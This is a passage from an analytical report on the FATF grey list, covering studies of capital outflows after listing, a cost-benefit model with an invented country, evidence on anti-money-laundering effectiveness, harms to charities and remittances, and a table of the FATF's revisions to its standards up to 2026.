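| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because these researchers measured different things. A 15% fall in bank lending may be a small sum in a country that borrows little from foreign banks. Annual figures can also hide a sharp drop that lasts one quarter, which is one reason the older studies could have missed an effect.

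A harder problem is that the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway. Greece is an extreme example. It was listed in February 2010, just as investors were losing confidence in its government's debt, and the money that left that spring did not leave because of its anti-money-laundering laws. Greece is in some of the IMF paper's estimates. The paper removes extreme values and controls for credit ratings, but to avoid other statistical problems it uses each country's ratings and economic figures from a year earlier. These controls cannot account for a crisis that breaks out in the same quarter as the listing.

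Anticipation makes the effect of a listing even harder to measure. A listing surprises few people in the business, because the evaluation report is public and the observation year follows it. Kida and Paetzold found that money began to leave a few quarters before the announcement, apparently because residents knew more than foreigners about what was coming. Comparing the quarter before a listing with the quarter after therefore misses the early departures. Including earlier quarters captures them, but also counts money that left because of the bad evaluation itself or the bad government behind it.

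Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the two by looking for a sudden break in inflows when the list was published. If the trend was smooth before and after, a break exactly at the listing date is more likely to be due to the list. They found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4% of quarterly GDP at that point, somewhat over half of their estimate for the whole period around a listing. This is probably the best available measure of the listing's effect beyond what investors already knew, but the data are quarterly, so the break can only be dated to within three months.

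Small samples are the other major weakness. In the IMF paper, the observations around a listing make up only 0.7% of the data, so a few unusual countries could change the result a lot. Morse's analysis included only ten of the 47 countries that the FATF had listed, because many lacked figures on debt, inflation and other controls. Two other political scientists later repeated it without those controls, which let them include all 47. The estimated fall in bank lending shrank from about 14% to about 2%, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They then extended the data to 2020, used a newer method suited to countries listed at different times, and found no clear effect on bank lending, portfolio investment or direct investment.

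Their explanation is that banks don't need the FATF's list. Large banks buy detailed information on individual customers from specialist firms and check them against hundreds of other lists, so knowing that a customer's country is grey-listed adds little. A standard questionnaire that the biggest global banks use to vet other banks has more than 100 questions, none about grey-listing. This is hard to reconcile with the account of software reacting as soon as the FATF publishes. Perhaps each account is right about different customers, and a country's status matters most for small clients that a bank won't spend money to research.

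The negative result is also less conclusive than it looks. The margin of error on bank lending in the extended analysis runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which is compatible with no effect but also with one twice the size of Morse's. The newer work does show that the very large estimates came from small samples and shrank when researchers added more listed countries. The IMF paper's successor likewise used a similar technique on more listings and got a result about a third as large. A modest average loss of inflows, concentrated in poorer countries that depend on foreign banks, now seems more likely than either a fall of 7.6% or none at all.

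### The loss that governments fear

Governments act before economists settle this. Shortly before the FATF listed Malta in June 2021, the local news site The Shift News published *Malta's foreign capital inflow could drop* (2021), which used the IMF paper to forecast a possible loss of almost a quarter of a billion euros and gave the figure in its headline. The estimate came from an average over 28 listed countries, most of them much poorer than Malta and outside the euro. Malta was in the IMF's data only as a country the FATF had never listed. But a minister who read the headline had an obvious reason to act and no better estimate to go by.

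Fear of this kind probably explains more of the reform than the measured losses do. Governments often begin to legislate during the observation year, before the list has caused them any losses. Researchers also agree much more about the laws that follow a listing than about the capital outflows. Almost all of Morse's listed countries passed the law within five years, whereas one would expect those that suffered little to lose interest in reform if actual losses were the main motive.

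The fear can be rational. Economists estimate the average loss, but a finance minister worries about a loss like Vanuatu's. Passing a law or paying consultants to help with an evaluation is a small burden by comparison. A government that has overestimated the danger also has trouble learning so, because if it reforms and stays off the list, it never finds out what a listing would have cost. Its officials can reasonably say that the reform prevented one. The threat stays credible because some losses are real, even if they are rarer or smaller than people believe.

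Since only part of the lost capital returns after removal, the threat of listing is strongest before a country is listed. A government that has already lost its correspondent banks has less to gain by reforming quickly. This may be one reason some countries stay listed for years, although many also lack the staff to carry out the action plan, and a government such as Vietnam's may have other priorities. The FATF responds to slow reform by threatening harsher measures, as it did with the Philippines and has now done with Vietnam.

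The threat of grey-listing puts the most pressure on countries that most need foreign banks, which are not necessarily the countries whose weak controls do the most harm abroad. Germany could take its time over terrorist-financing laws because the FATF had not listed it and investors would have been slow to leave even if it had. A small trading economy with one remaining correspondent bank can't risk the same delay, even if very little criminal money passes through the country. The penalty also depends little on which rules are missing, because banks respond to the listing itself and relief comes only when the country has completed all or nearly all of its action plan. A government that depends on foreign banks therefore has a strong reason to adopt all the rules, including those it would not have chosen for their own sake.

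## Why governments adopt rules that may not pay at home

A government deciding whether to adopt a set of AML/CFT rules has to consider the grey list as well as its own citizens. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, including what banks and their customers spend, and B the yearly benefit inside the country, for example from less crime or more tax collected. Let p be the probability that the country will be on the grey list in a given year if it refuses, and L the loss it expects from a year on the list. A government that weighs these amounts will adopt the rules when:

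C − B < p × L

If the rules' domestic benefits (B) exceed their costs (C), a government has reason to adopt them regardless of the list. If C is larger, the government will adopt them only if its fear of being listed outweighs the difference.

Suppose that Arvia, the invented country whose grades sent it to the review group, has a GDP of $20 billion a year. The reforms would cost $60 million a year and bring in $10 million, leaving Arvia $50 million a year worse off at home. Without them, its probability of being listed, p, is 0.5. If its ministers think a year on the list would cost 2% of GDP, or $400 million, the expected loss is $200 million and they adopt the reforms. If they think it would cost 0.1% of GDP, or $20 million, the expected loss is only $10 million and they refuse.

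The reforms have the same costs and effects in both cases, and only the ministers' beliefs about the loss, L, differ. The reforms break even if L is $100 million, or 0.5% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate of about 1% of GDP a year doesn't show whether Arvia's loss would exceed that amount, because it measures capital flows rather than income.

Adopting the rules seldom removes the risk of listing. If the reforms cut Arvia's chance of listing from 50% to 20%, they would reduce its expected loss by only 0.3 × L, so L would have to exceed about $167 million to justify them. A single rule's effect on p also depends on how close the country is to the thresholds for referral, so a government near a threshold may keep a rule that achieves almost nothing.

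Ministers may also count costs and benefits differently from their citizens. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) is an independent study of IMF evaluations that use the FATF's method. It suggests that so few people criticise the system in public because no bank loses ground to a competitor when all face the same rules, and because some critics may be afraid of annoying their regulator. Governments can gain status from good grades and get foreign help in training their officials. Some rulers also gain a way to watch their opponents' money, which they may count as a benefit though their citizens would not.

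### Adoption ahead of local need

*Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (Sharman and Chaikin, 2009) noted that a large majority of developing states had recently adopted much the same package of policies against money laundering. The article describes an effective system as a luxury good, which is a heavier burden for a poor country than for a rich one. Halliday and colleagues found an example in Mauritius, which had 25 posts in its financial intelligence unit for 1.3 million people. At the same ratio, a country of 65 million would have 1,250 posts.

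The political scientist Sharman had examined the package's spread in an article the year before. Some governments acted under direct threat, especially after the FATF published its list of non-cooperative countries in 2000. Others copied what they thought was normal for a respectable state, and financial centres followed their rivals to avoid looking like the riskier place to do business. A government can adopt the rules for any of these reasons without finding out whether they work.

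The timing of reforms also suggests outside pressure. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) converted the grades of nearly all the world's countries to a scale from 1 to 4. In the roughly three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, a country's average technical grade rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points. In the next seven years or so, before the following evaluation, it rose by only 0.07. Local need can't easily explain this pattern, because money laundering doesn't follow the FATF's schedule. The figures probably exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the FATF revised its standards between the two rounds of evaluations. A country could improve its laws in those years and still get the same grade under the stricter standards.

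Countries prepared for evaluations in much the same way. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) looked closely at 59 of them. Nearly two-thirds had finished their assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the assessors arrived, and for more than half it was the first they had ever made. Many of these countries already had the rules, although in principle a country studies its risks first and then chooses rules to suit them.

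The same report contains the best-known figures on the gap between law and practice, which cover 120 countries evaluated by the end of 2021.

| Group | Technical grades of compliant or largely compliant | Effectiveness grades of high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Countries only in regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries | 76% | 21% |

The FATF's summary presents the 76% as a share of countries, but the note under its chart describes the figures as averages across the 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes. On that reading, a typical country had good grades on about 30 of the 40 Recommendations but only two of the 11 outcomes. The gap was especially wide for rules on who really owns companies. About half of the countries had adequate laws, but 9% applied them well.

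Part of the overall gap between technical and effectiveness grades comes from how the FATF counted. It updated the technical grades when a country improved its laws after the evaluation, but left the effectiveness grades unchanged after the report. For Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, the share of countries with a good technical grade was just over 50% at the time of evaluation and 75% after follow-up. Comparing both sets of grades at the time of evaluation would therefore show a smaller gap, though still a large one because effectiveness was so low. The effectiveness grades also have other problems. For example, Pol objects that many of them measure activity rather than its results.

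These figures are consistent with governments passing laws mainly to stay off the list and then making little use of them. Halliday and colleagues warned in 2014 that governments would build "Potemkin Villages" if compliance cost too much or got in the way of more popular programmes. IMF staff told them that the threat of listing was a "very good driving engine" for reform, but several added that it led countries to focus on the grades instead of the purpose behind them. The FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

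But low effectiveness doesn't prove that a country didn't need the laws. A country with widespread money laundering and no accountants in its police force would get the same grades as one whose government never meant to enforce the laws. Some governments had also passed their laws too recently to show results. The FATF's figures show that countries adopted rules faster than they learned to use them, and Sharman's account of how the rules spread probably explains why many poor countries adopted them, but neither shows how much each country needed them.

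### What the rules are known to achieve

Halliday and colleagues interviewed officials at the IMF and the FATF, examined four IMF evaluations in detail and visited Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated the system's benefits, and that no international body had seriously tried to add up its benefits or its costs. The FATF had relied on the plausible idea that countries which followed its standards would have less laundering and therefore less serious crime. The study also credits the FATF with a political achievement in getting so many countries to adopt compatible laws, which makes it easier for their police to cooperate.

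Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that criminals generate $3 trillion a year and that the policy helps authorities intercept about $3 billion of it. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times as much as authorities recover.

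Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. According to Fracassi and colleagues, estimates of the share of illicit money that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate range from 0.1% to 1.1%, and recoveries at the top of that range would be $33 billion. Estimates of direct compliance costs range from $200 billion to $400 billion a year, and banks would do some of the required checks anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

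A more serious problem is that recovered money is a poor measure of benefit, because the rules' value depends on how much crime they prevent. A rule that deterred all drug trafficking would recover nothing, so it would be a complete failure by Pol's ratio. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm to other people, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of the crime in Pol's estimate to justify $300 billion a year. If the harm is five times the income, as it might be for human trafficking, they would have to prevent only 2%. By Pol's figures, recoveries fall far short of the system's cost, but the figures don't measure how much crime the rules prevent.

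Later reviews have been almost as pessimistic. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the system complicated, expensive and apparently "far from effective", though they accept that its effectiveness is hard to measure. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They did find evidence that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Both findings can be true, because bank records can help convict a trafficker who had no trouble laundering the money.

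Fracassi and colleagues provide the best test so far of what happens when a country tightens its rules. Because each round of evaluations mostly follows the order of the last, the date of a country's evaluation is unlikely to depend on how its economy is doing. The researchers matched each evaluated country with five others that had similar incomes, populations and earlier grades but were not under evaluation, and compared the two groups from two years before the evaluation report to four years after it.

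Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31%, while drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change. Fracassi and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the rules have no effect on crime. Crime data are full of errors, four years may be too short, and better detection can raise recorded crime even when actual crime falls. Nazzari and Reuter are more certain. In a passage quoted by the news site Wired-Gov, they call the system's failure to reduce either laundering or the crimes behind it "uncontested".

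Trade between the evaluated country and its partners was 3.7% lower on average over the four years, with most of the fall in the third and fourth years. But foreign direct investment was 8.1% higher, perhaps because investors making a long commitment value a cleaner financial system. If so, some countries have a reason to adopt the rules even without a threat. Trade and investment totals are not income, so one can't simply subtract the loss from the gain. Some of the lost trade may also have been fake, since launderers often move money by putting false prices on invoices, and losing that trade would be a success.

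B could also be substantial where corruption is the main problem. The rules let the authorities see far more of what passes through the banks, and Sharman suggests using that information against corrupt officials. Whether this works depends on who controls the information, since a minister who takes bribes is unlikely to ask the financial intelligence unit to investigate them. The wider claim that laundering holds back poor economies has less support. Williams (2008), who studied why development agencies promote these rules, had great difficulty finding substantial evidence that laundering affects growth. Maslen cites newer research that finds harm to development, but poor countries with a lot of laundering usually also have weak courts and corrupt officials, which would slow growth anyway.

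### De-risking, exclusion and pressure on charities

Compliance budgets don't include the harm to people who lose access to banks. In Somalia, up to 40% of families receive money from relatives abroad. When Halliday and colleagues wrote, migrants were sending home about $1.3 billion a year, far more than the country received in humanitarian aid. Transfers were usually under $300 and sometimes only $35. Western banks had begun to close the accounts of the companies that transferred this money.

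Barclays, a British bank, planned to close the accounts of Dahabshiil, one of the main companies sending money to Somalia, but in 2013 an English court ordered it to keep them open until a full trial. The case illustrates de-risking, since Barclays' decision threatened every family that used the company, including those nobody suspected of anything. Halliday and colleagues point out that a single report like this doesn't establish how widespread the damage was.

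Customer checks can also exclude people directly. Someone without a passport or a fixed address may be unable to prove who they are, and a small trader may decide that the paperwork isn't worth it. Halliday and colleagues expected this to be worst in countries where many people already rely on cash. Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of the rules, since the police can trace bank transfers more easily than cash.

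Charities and campaign groups face the same burdens as other customers, and some face worse ones. A small association may not be able to afford the registration and reporting that the rules require. Several experienced assessors told Halliday and colleagues that in some countries a working AML/CFT system had let authoritarian rulers repress opponents in new ways, by shutting them out of banks, watching their accounts or prosecuting them for failing to disclose information.

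Uganda, for example, was on the grey list in December 2020 when its financial intelligence unit had banks freeze the accounts of several civil-society groups on suspicion of terrorist financing. A general election was weeks away. The groups included the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network. The authorities lifted the freeze in February 2021, after the election. Police also arrested Nicholas Opiyo, a human rights lawyer, in December 2020, and prosecutors charged him with money laundering over a grant to his organisation. They dropped the case in September 2021.

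Kenya passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act in 2012, when it was on one of the FATF's public lists and needed stronger laws on terrorist financing to get off. In April 2015, after the armed group al-Shabaab killed 148 people at a university in Garissa, the government named two human rights groups, Haki Africa and Muslims for Human Rights, among suspected supporters of terrorism. Banks froze their accounts. A court cleared both groups of links to terrorism in June and ordered the banks to release the money in November, seven months after the freeze.

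The FATF did not ask either government to do this, and governments that want to act against their critics usually have other laws they can use. But its standards did require powers to freeze money quickly on suspicion of terrorism, and a government could present using those powers as compliance with an international obligation. The FATF has since revised its rule on charities to discourage this abuse. Halliday and colleagues add that groups like these are often the ones campaigning against corruption, so a country that silences them may end up with more dirty money.

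### Harm to other countries

The defenders' best reply is that the rules mostly protect people abroad. For example, a gang might defraud pensioners in Canada and move the money through a bank in Arvia. To include this in the calculation, let E be the yearly benefit of Arvia's rules to people in other countries. The world as a whole gains from the rules when C is less than B + E, which, with the earlier figures, means when E is more than $50 million a year.

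The threat of listing can make up for a government's indifference to E. Economists often recommend taxing pollution for the same reason, since a factory owner who pays for the damage will take it into account. If E is $80 million a year, Arvia's rules are worth having even though Arvia loses $50 million a year. Arvia's losses alone therefore don't show that the pressure is mistaken, though they may be a reason for the countries that benefit to pay some of the cost.

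A pollution tax works well only if it is roughly as large as the damage, and nothing in the listing process keeps p × L close to E. If Arvia's ministers fear a loss of 2% of GDP, they will adopt the rules whether E is $80 million or $5 million. In the second case, the world would be $45 million a year better off without the rules. L depends mostly on how much a country needs foreign banks, while E depends mostly on how much criminal money passes through it.

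The benefit abroad also depends on what other countries do. If Arvia tightens its rules and the gang moves its accounts to a neighbour, Arvia has paid $60 million and the Canadian pensioners are no safer. If every country tightens its rules at once, the gang has no easy place to move its accounts. This supports the FATF's insistence on worldwide standards and explains why a government might reasonably refuse to act unless others do.

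A gap in a large financial centre can also waste much of what small countries spend on the rules they have adopted. Nazzari and Reuter found that the countries which pushed for the system have been unwilling to implement critical parts of it. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises their review, includes the United States among these countries. A poor country can't close such a gap by improving its own grades.

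### The evidence a global test would need

To show that the rules' benefits exceed their costs worldwide, researchers would have to estimate how much crime there would be without them. They would then have to value the crime prevented, subtract any that merely moved to another country, and compare the result with the full cost, including lost remittances and charities' frozen funds. Halliday and colleagues think this is too ambitious for the system as a whole, since nobody knows what the world would look like without it. They suggest testing major parts separately to see whether any cost more than they are likely to return.

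Such a test must also specify its starting point. The economist Ferwerda (2018) distinguishes between whether a policy was worth introducing and whether it is worth continuing. Only the first calculation includes the money that countries have already spent on writing laws and setting up financial intelligence units, which they can't get back. A government considering repeal needs only the second calculation, and it could be right to keep a system that was not worth building.

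Researchers have some of the evidence. Fracassi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Colombia, where stricter enforcement reduced criminals' bank deposits but also reduced lending to businesses with no connection to them. Their own results cover detection, trade and investment in many countries. Neither study measures E, because both look for effects inside the country that tightened its rules. Comparing evaluated countries with others could even hide a benefit abroad. If Arvia's reforms reduced fraud in the countries it was compared with, crime would fall in both groups and the difference would shrink.

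To measure E, researchers would have to follow criminal money across borders before and after a country tightened its rules, and see whether crime fell in the countries the money came from. Banks and financial intelligence units hold much of the necessary data but can rarely share it. No published study has done this for the FATF standards as a whole, so it remains unproven whether their global benefits exceed their costs.

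A single government has little reason to pay for the research. If it found a rule wasteful, repealing it could still put the country on the grey list. If it found a large E, most of the gain would go to foreigners. International bodies are better placed to do the research. Halliday and colleagues urged the IMF in 2014 to measure both benefits and costs, and in 2022 the FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, promised a more evidence-based approach with better data. Three years later, Nazzari and Reuter found a consensus that the system works poorly but almost no discussion of substantial reforms.

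## How the standards have grown and where they have been loosened

The natural time to weigh the burden of the FATF's rules is when it writes or revises a standard, because nobody weighs it when assessors grade a country or the plenary lists one. The FATF has made at least 27 revisions since issuing the first Recommendations in 1990. Most increased what countries must do, while four, all since 2016, reduced it.

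### How a standard changes

Some proposals start outside the FATF. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF responds to threats identified by the United Nations Security Council, the G20 group of large economies or the FATF itself. Its president, who serves for two years, also sets priorities, and some recent changes were a president's project.

Other proposals come from the FATF's research on criminal methods, known as typologies. Police, other agencies and, increasingly, banks contribute cases that show how launderers use a particular product or industry. The FATF then considers whether the criminals are exploiting a gap in the rules or a rule that countries apply badly. It may issue guidance or amend the standard, though it doesn't always add a rule. A 2009 study examined laundering through football, for example, but the FATF never required countries to supervise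 football clubs.

A working group drafts the amendment. The regional bodies, the IMF, the World Bank and observers can take part, and the FATF consults private firms and sometimes the general public. The plenary then adopts the text by consensus. Firms can complain about costs during the consultation, but the FATF's mandate doesn't require anyone to estimate them.

The need for consensus makes every change difficult, but it probably protects old rules more than it blocks new ones. A proposal to add a rule often comes with a report full of criminal cases. Someone who wants to remove a rule has to persuade every member that criminals won't exploit the change, so a single doubtful government can keep the rule in place.

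An amendment affects grades only once assessors know how to test compliance with it. The plenary adopted detailed rules for crypto-assets in June 2019, and the FATF then began to revise its assessment method (FATF 2019). It agreed on the new tests that October. Countries it had already evaluated had to meet the new rules during follow-up rather than at their next full evaluation.

### The revisions since 1990

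The FATF (2012) publishes the current Recommendations with a list of amendments up to February 2025. Most of the earlier dates appear in LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a copy of the FATF's own account. In the table, "wider" means that the rules were extended to new crimes, assets or businesses, and "tighter" means that they required more on matters they already covered. "Looser" means that a revision removed or limited a duty, or allowed lighter checks. Numbers in brackets refer to Recommendations.

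| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | First 40 Recommendations, aimed at drug money | Start |
| 1996 | Proceeds of other serious crimes | Wider |
| October 2001 | Eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing | Wider |
| June 2003 | Full revision, with duties for lawyers, estate agents and others | Wider |
| October 2004 | Ninth Special Recommendation, on cash carried across borders | Wider |
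| February 2012 | All standards merged into 40; weapons proliferation added | Wider |
| February 2013 | Limits on professional secrecy when other countries ask for legal help (37) | Tighter |
| October 2015 | Financing of travel by foreign terrorist fighters (5) | Wider |
| June 2016 | Supervision only for charities at risk of abuse (8) | Looser |
| October 2016 | Oil and other assets count as terrorist funds (5) | Wider |
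| June 2017 | Wording matched to UN proliferation sanctions (7) | Neutral |
| November 2017 | Sharing of suspicions within financial groups (18) | Tighter |
| November 2017 | Ban on tipping off customers reconciled with that sharing (21) | Neutral |
| February 2018 | Compatibility with privacy law; agencies to share information (2) | Neutral |
| October 2018 | Virtual assets (15) | Wider |
| June 2019 | Detailed duties for virtual-asset firms (15) | Tighter |
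| October 2020 | Assessment of the risk that someone evades proliferation sanctions (1) | Wider |
| October 2020 | Framework for cooperation between national agencies (2) | Tighter |
| June 2021 | Proliferation duties spelled out for virtual-asset firms (15) | Neutral |
| October 2021 | Types of environmental crime clarified | Neutral |
| October 2021 | Group-wide controls for non-financial businesses (23) | Tighter |
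| March 2022 | Who really owns companies (24) | Tighter |
| February 2023 | Who really owns or benefits from trusts (25) | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Recovery of criminal assets (4, 30, 31, 38) | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Focused, risk-based measures on charities (8) | Looser |
| February 2025 | Proportionality and simpler checks where risk is low (1) | Looser |
| June 2025 | Information that accompanies payments (16) | Tighter |
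| June 2026 | Humanitarian exemption from sanctions (6) | Looser |

By this count, nine revisions widened the rules, nine tightened them, four loosened them and five were neutral. Some of these labels are debatable. The 2012 revision, for example, added a new subject but also gave countries more freedom in some areas by putting the risk-based approach at the centre of the standards. The FATF's own descriptions are little help in sorting the changes, because it calls many of them clarifications, including the one that extended the standards to the whole crypto industry.

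A count also gives a few changed words the same weight as a newly regulated industry. The number of Recommendations is no better as a measure, because there are still 40. The FATF has mostly expanded the interpretive notes, the definitions and the criteria under each Recommendation.

### Virtual assets, from guidance to a review of crypto hubs

Virtual assets, the FATF's term for bitcoin and other crypto-assets, are a good example of how an addition to the standards develops. The FATF studied their risks in June 2014 and at first issued only guidance, mainly on the exchanges where people swap crypto-assets for ordinary money. In October 2018 it amended Recommendation 15 to cover virtual assets and the businesses that handle them for customers, and in June 2019 it added an interpretive note setting out the duties.

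A country must now assess the risks, license or register crypto businesses, supervise them, and find and punish those that operate without permission. The businesses must check their customers and report suspicious transactions. They must also follow the Travel Rule, which requires them to include the sender's and recipient's details with each transfer. Banks already had to do this for wire transfers, but crypto businesses had no common system for passing on the information. A government can also ban crypto businesses instead of regulating them.

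The FATF has reported on countries' progress every year since 2020. In its seventh report, the FATF (2026) counted 149 countries with a published grade on the new rules. One was compliant and 51 were largely compliant, so about 65% still fell short more than seven years after the amendment. In 2022 the share was 77%, but evaluators had graded only 53 countries by then, so some of the difference may come from which countries they had graded.

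The FATF also surveys governments, and some of the progress it reports from these surveys is doubtful. The share of countries that said they had assessed crypto risks rose from 76% in 2025 to 86% in 2026 because fewer countries answered the question, 145 instead of 163. The number that said they had done so was 124 in both years. Evaluators, who check such claims, found that only 48 of 149 countries fully or mostly met the requirement to assess the risks and act on them.

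Bans have become more common as the FATF has pressed countries to act. In 2023, 16 countries told the FATF that they fully or partly prohibited crypto businesses, and by 2025 the number was 33. It was still 33 in 2026, although the FATF describes a steady increase because the percentage went up. Bans seldom earn a good grade, because a country must still assess the risks and catch people who ignore the ban. Only six of the 33 were largely compliant. A ban may still look like an easy way to comply to a government without trained supervisors. The FATF's standard may therefore be leading some countries to adopt bans, even though the FATF worries that more bans could cause trouble if governments can't enforce them.

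Each addition has also exposed another gap. In 2026 the FATF published separate reports on offshore crypto firms, on stablecoins (crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value) and on decentralised finance, in which software carries out transactions without a conventional intermediary. Its rules apply to a decentralised service only if someone controls it, even if that person is hard to identify. Of 142 countries, 44 said their measures covered decentralised finance, but only two had ever licensed or registered such a service.

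In October 2026 the FATF plenary went beyond yearly reports and decided on a targeted review of places with significant virtual-asset activity, according to the Taiwanese news report *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (品傳媒, 2026). The FATF will publish the first results in June 2027 and more that October. It says it will use objective criteria to choose the countries, but it has published neither the criteria nor a list of names. The chosen countries will get faster follow-up and help with training.

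The review should make a weak grade on Recommendation 15 matter more. The Recommendation is not one of the six core ones, so until now a country with good grades elsewhere could do badly on it with little risk of referral. The review is also better targeted than a demand that all 205 jurisdictions catch up at once, because it concentrates on the places where crypto business takes place. But it measures success by how fully countries apply the rules. The FATF's yearly figures likewise cover laws, licences and inspections, and don't show how much fraud or laundering the rules have prevented.

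The FATF tightened Recommendation 16, its rule for ordinary payments, in June 2025. The rule now takes account of the payment companies that have taken over some of the work of banks, and it covers fraud protections such as checking a recipient's bank details. The G20 had asked for payments that were faster and cheaper as well as more transparent. To spare small payments, the FATF did not change the minimum information for those under $1,000, as Mondaq's *FATF revises AML standards for certain funds transfers* notes. Card purchases keep their exemption from the full requirements. The FATF (2025) gave countries until the end of 2030 to apply the changes, so firms have years to prepare.

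### Where the FATF has loosened its rules

In February 2021, under its German president, Marcus Pleyer, the FATF began to study the harm its standards were causing, which charities and human rights groups had complained about for years. The study covered de-risking, people shut out of banking, the targeting of charities and the abuse of financial powers against individuals. It changed no rules, and the FATF attributed the harm mainly to countries applying the standards wrongly. This diagnosis shaped what came later, because it implied that the standards needed clearer wording and that none had to be dropped.

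In its original text on charities, from 2001, the FATF described them as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments took this as a reason to regulate all of them. A network of charities, the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, campaigned against this. In June 2016 the FATF revised Recommendation 8 to limit supervision and monitoring to the charities at risk, in line with its own 2014 study of terrorist abuse, which had found that many charities were not at risk. Research on criminal methods can therefore lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones. The FATF went further in the October 2023 amendment, telling countries to use focused measures based on risk.

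Together these changes removed most of the justification for blanket regulation of charities, though countries must still deal with the risky ones. Assessors can mark a country down for disproportionate measures. But Recommendation 8 is only one of 40 and not a core one, so an authoritarian government that wants to harass its critics may be willing to accept a low grade on it.

In October 2024 the FATF stopped giving priority to countries on the United Nations' list of least developed countries when choosing whom to put through the review that can lead to grey-listing, unless it thinks they pose a significant risk. Those that do enter the review can have two years of observation instead of one. Poorer countries and some regulators had long called the lists unfair. In 2022 the regulator Charles Littrell, quoted in Bullough's *Holding the U.S. to account, Tether exits EU & Congo's conflict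 coltan*, asked why small, relatively poor and nonwhite jurisdictions got the blame in the rankings when most dirty money passed through the largest and richest ones.

Even with this relief, a least developed country must still adopt all 40 Recommendations and will still get bad grades if it doesn't, but it is less likely to lose foreign banks as a result. The relief did not work immediately. In February 2025 the FATF grey-listed Laos and Nepal, which are both on the UN list, after reviews that had begun under the old rules. None of the four countries it added in 2026 is on the UN list. The British presidency that began in July 2026 has promised "proportionate assessments of lower capacity countries", which Bullough takes as a hint that the FATF will stop criticising poor countries for imperfect laws when they launder little money.

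**Low-risk customers.** The February 2025 change to Recommendation 1 was a main aim of the Mexican presidency, and the US Treasury backed it. The change was meant to make countries study where risk is low as well as where it is high, and use simpler checks where appropriate, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024). Comsure's *FATF's 2025 implementation of revisions to the FATF Standards* (2025) reports that "proportionate" replaced "commensurate" throughout the Recommendations. A proportionate measure corresponds to the level of risk and effectively reduces that risk.

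The more important change is that countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is lower, which used to be optional. Assessors can mark down a country whose law requires full checks for everyone, but they can't make banks use the simpler ones. A bank may face a large fine if it asks for too few documents, but it loses only one small account if it asks a poor customer for too many. Unless national regulators change how they punish mistakes, many banks will probably carry on as before.

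**Misuse against civil society.** In June 2025 the FATF approved new procedures for cases in which a government disrupts charities or aid work under the guise of AML/CFT controls. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards* calls this a top priority of the Mexican presidency and says the Treasury was closely involved. The procedures don't change any duty in the Recommendations, but they let the FATF take up a case like those in Uganda and Kenya without waiting years for the next evaluation. The Treasury mentions no penalty, and using the procedures would be delicate because the FATF would have to tell a member government that its terrorism case is a pretext.

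The June 2026 amendment to Recommendation 6 went furthest in removing a duty. Countries no longer have to freeze money and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs, even where terrorism sanctions would otherwise cover them. This is also the correction most likely to be enforced, because Recommendation 6 is a core recommendation that assessors already grade.

The pressure for it came largely from the Security Council, which created the exemption in Resolution 2664 in December 2022 and renewed it for sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State in Resolution 2761 two years later. The FATF adopted the exemption three and a half years after the first resolution and 18 months after the second, but it took only 13 months to add the Council's September 2014 demands on foreign terrorist fighters. The delay is consistent with critics' view that the FATF is quicker to add restrictions than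 exceptions, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The FATF also had some reason to wait, because the first exemption from the al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions was temporary.

The FATF has also changed its public statements on grey-listed countries to ask others not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work or remittances, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator. The FATF can't make banks comply, and they already ignore its statement that grey-listing requires no extra checks.

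### Whether "one-directional" is accurate

The phrase is wrong if taken literally. The FATF has loosened its rules four times in ten years. Of the five amendments since October 2023 (including two made that month), three loosened the rules. Someone who looked only at the past three years might think the FATF had changed course.

Over the whole period, though, 18 revisions added or tightened duties and four loosened them. The imbalance is larger in substance than in number, because no revision has withdrawn a whole Recommendation's worth of duties, released an industry from the rules or taken a crime off the list. The four that loosened duties protect charities, aid and low-risk customers from the rules' worst side effects, and none began with a finding that a rule's burdens outweighed its benefits.

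The FATF has a permanent working group on criminal methods, which police and prosecutors supply with cases, but it has no equivalent group to look for rules that have stopped being useful. Changes that loosened the standards have instead depended on a campaign by charities, a Security Council resolution or a president who cared about the subject. Mexico's presidency, from July 2024 to June 2026, accounts for the relief for the poorest countries, the proportionality change, the procedures on misuse and the humanitarian exemption. A president with other interests might not have made any of these changes. The FATF has since given poorer countries a more regular voice by admitting as an observer the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, which represents financial regulators from 83 developing economies.

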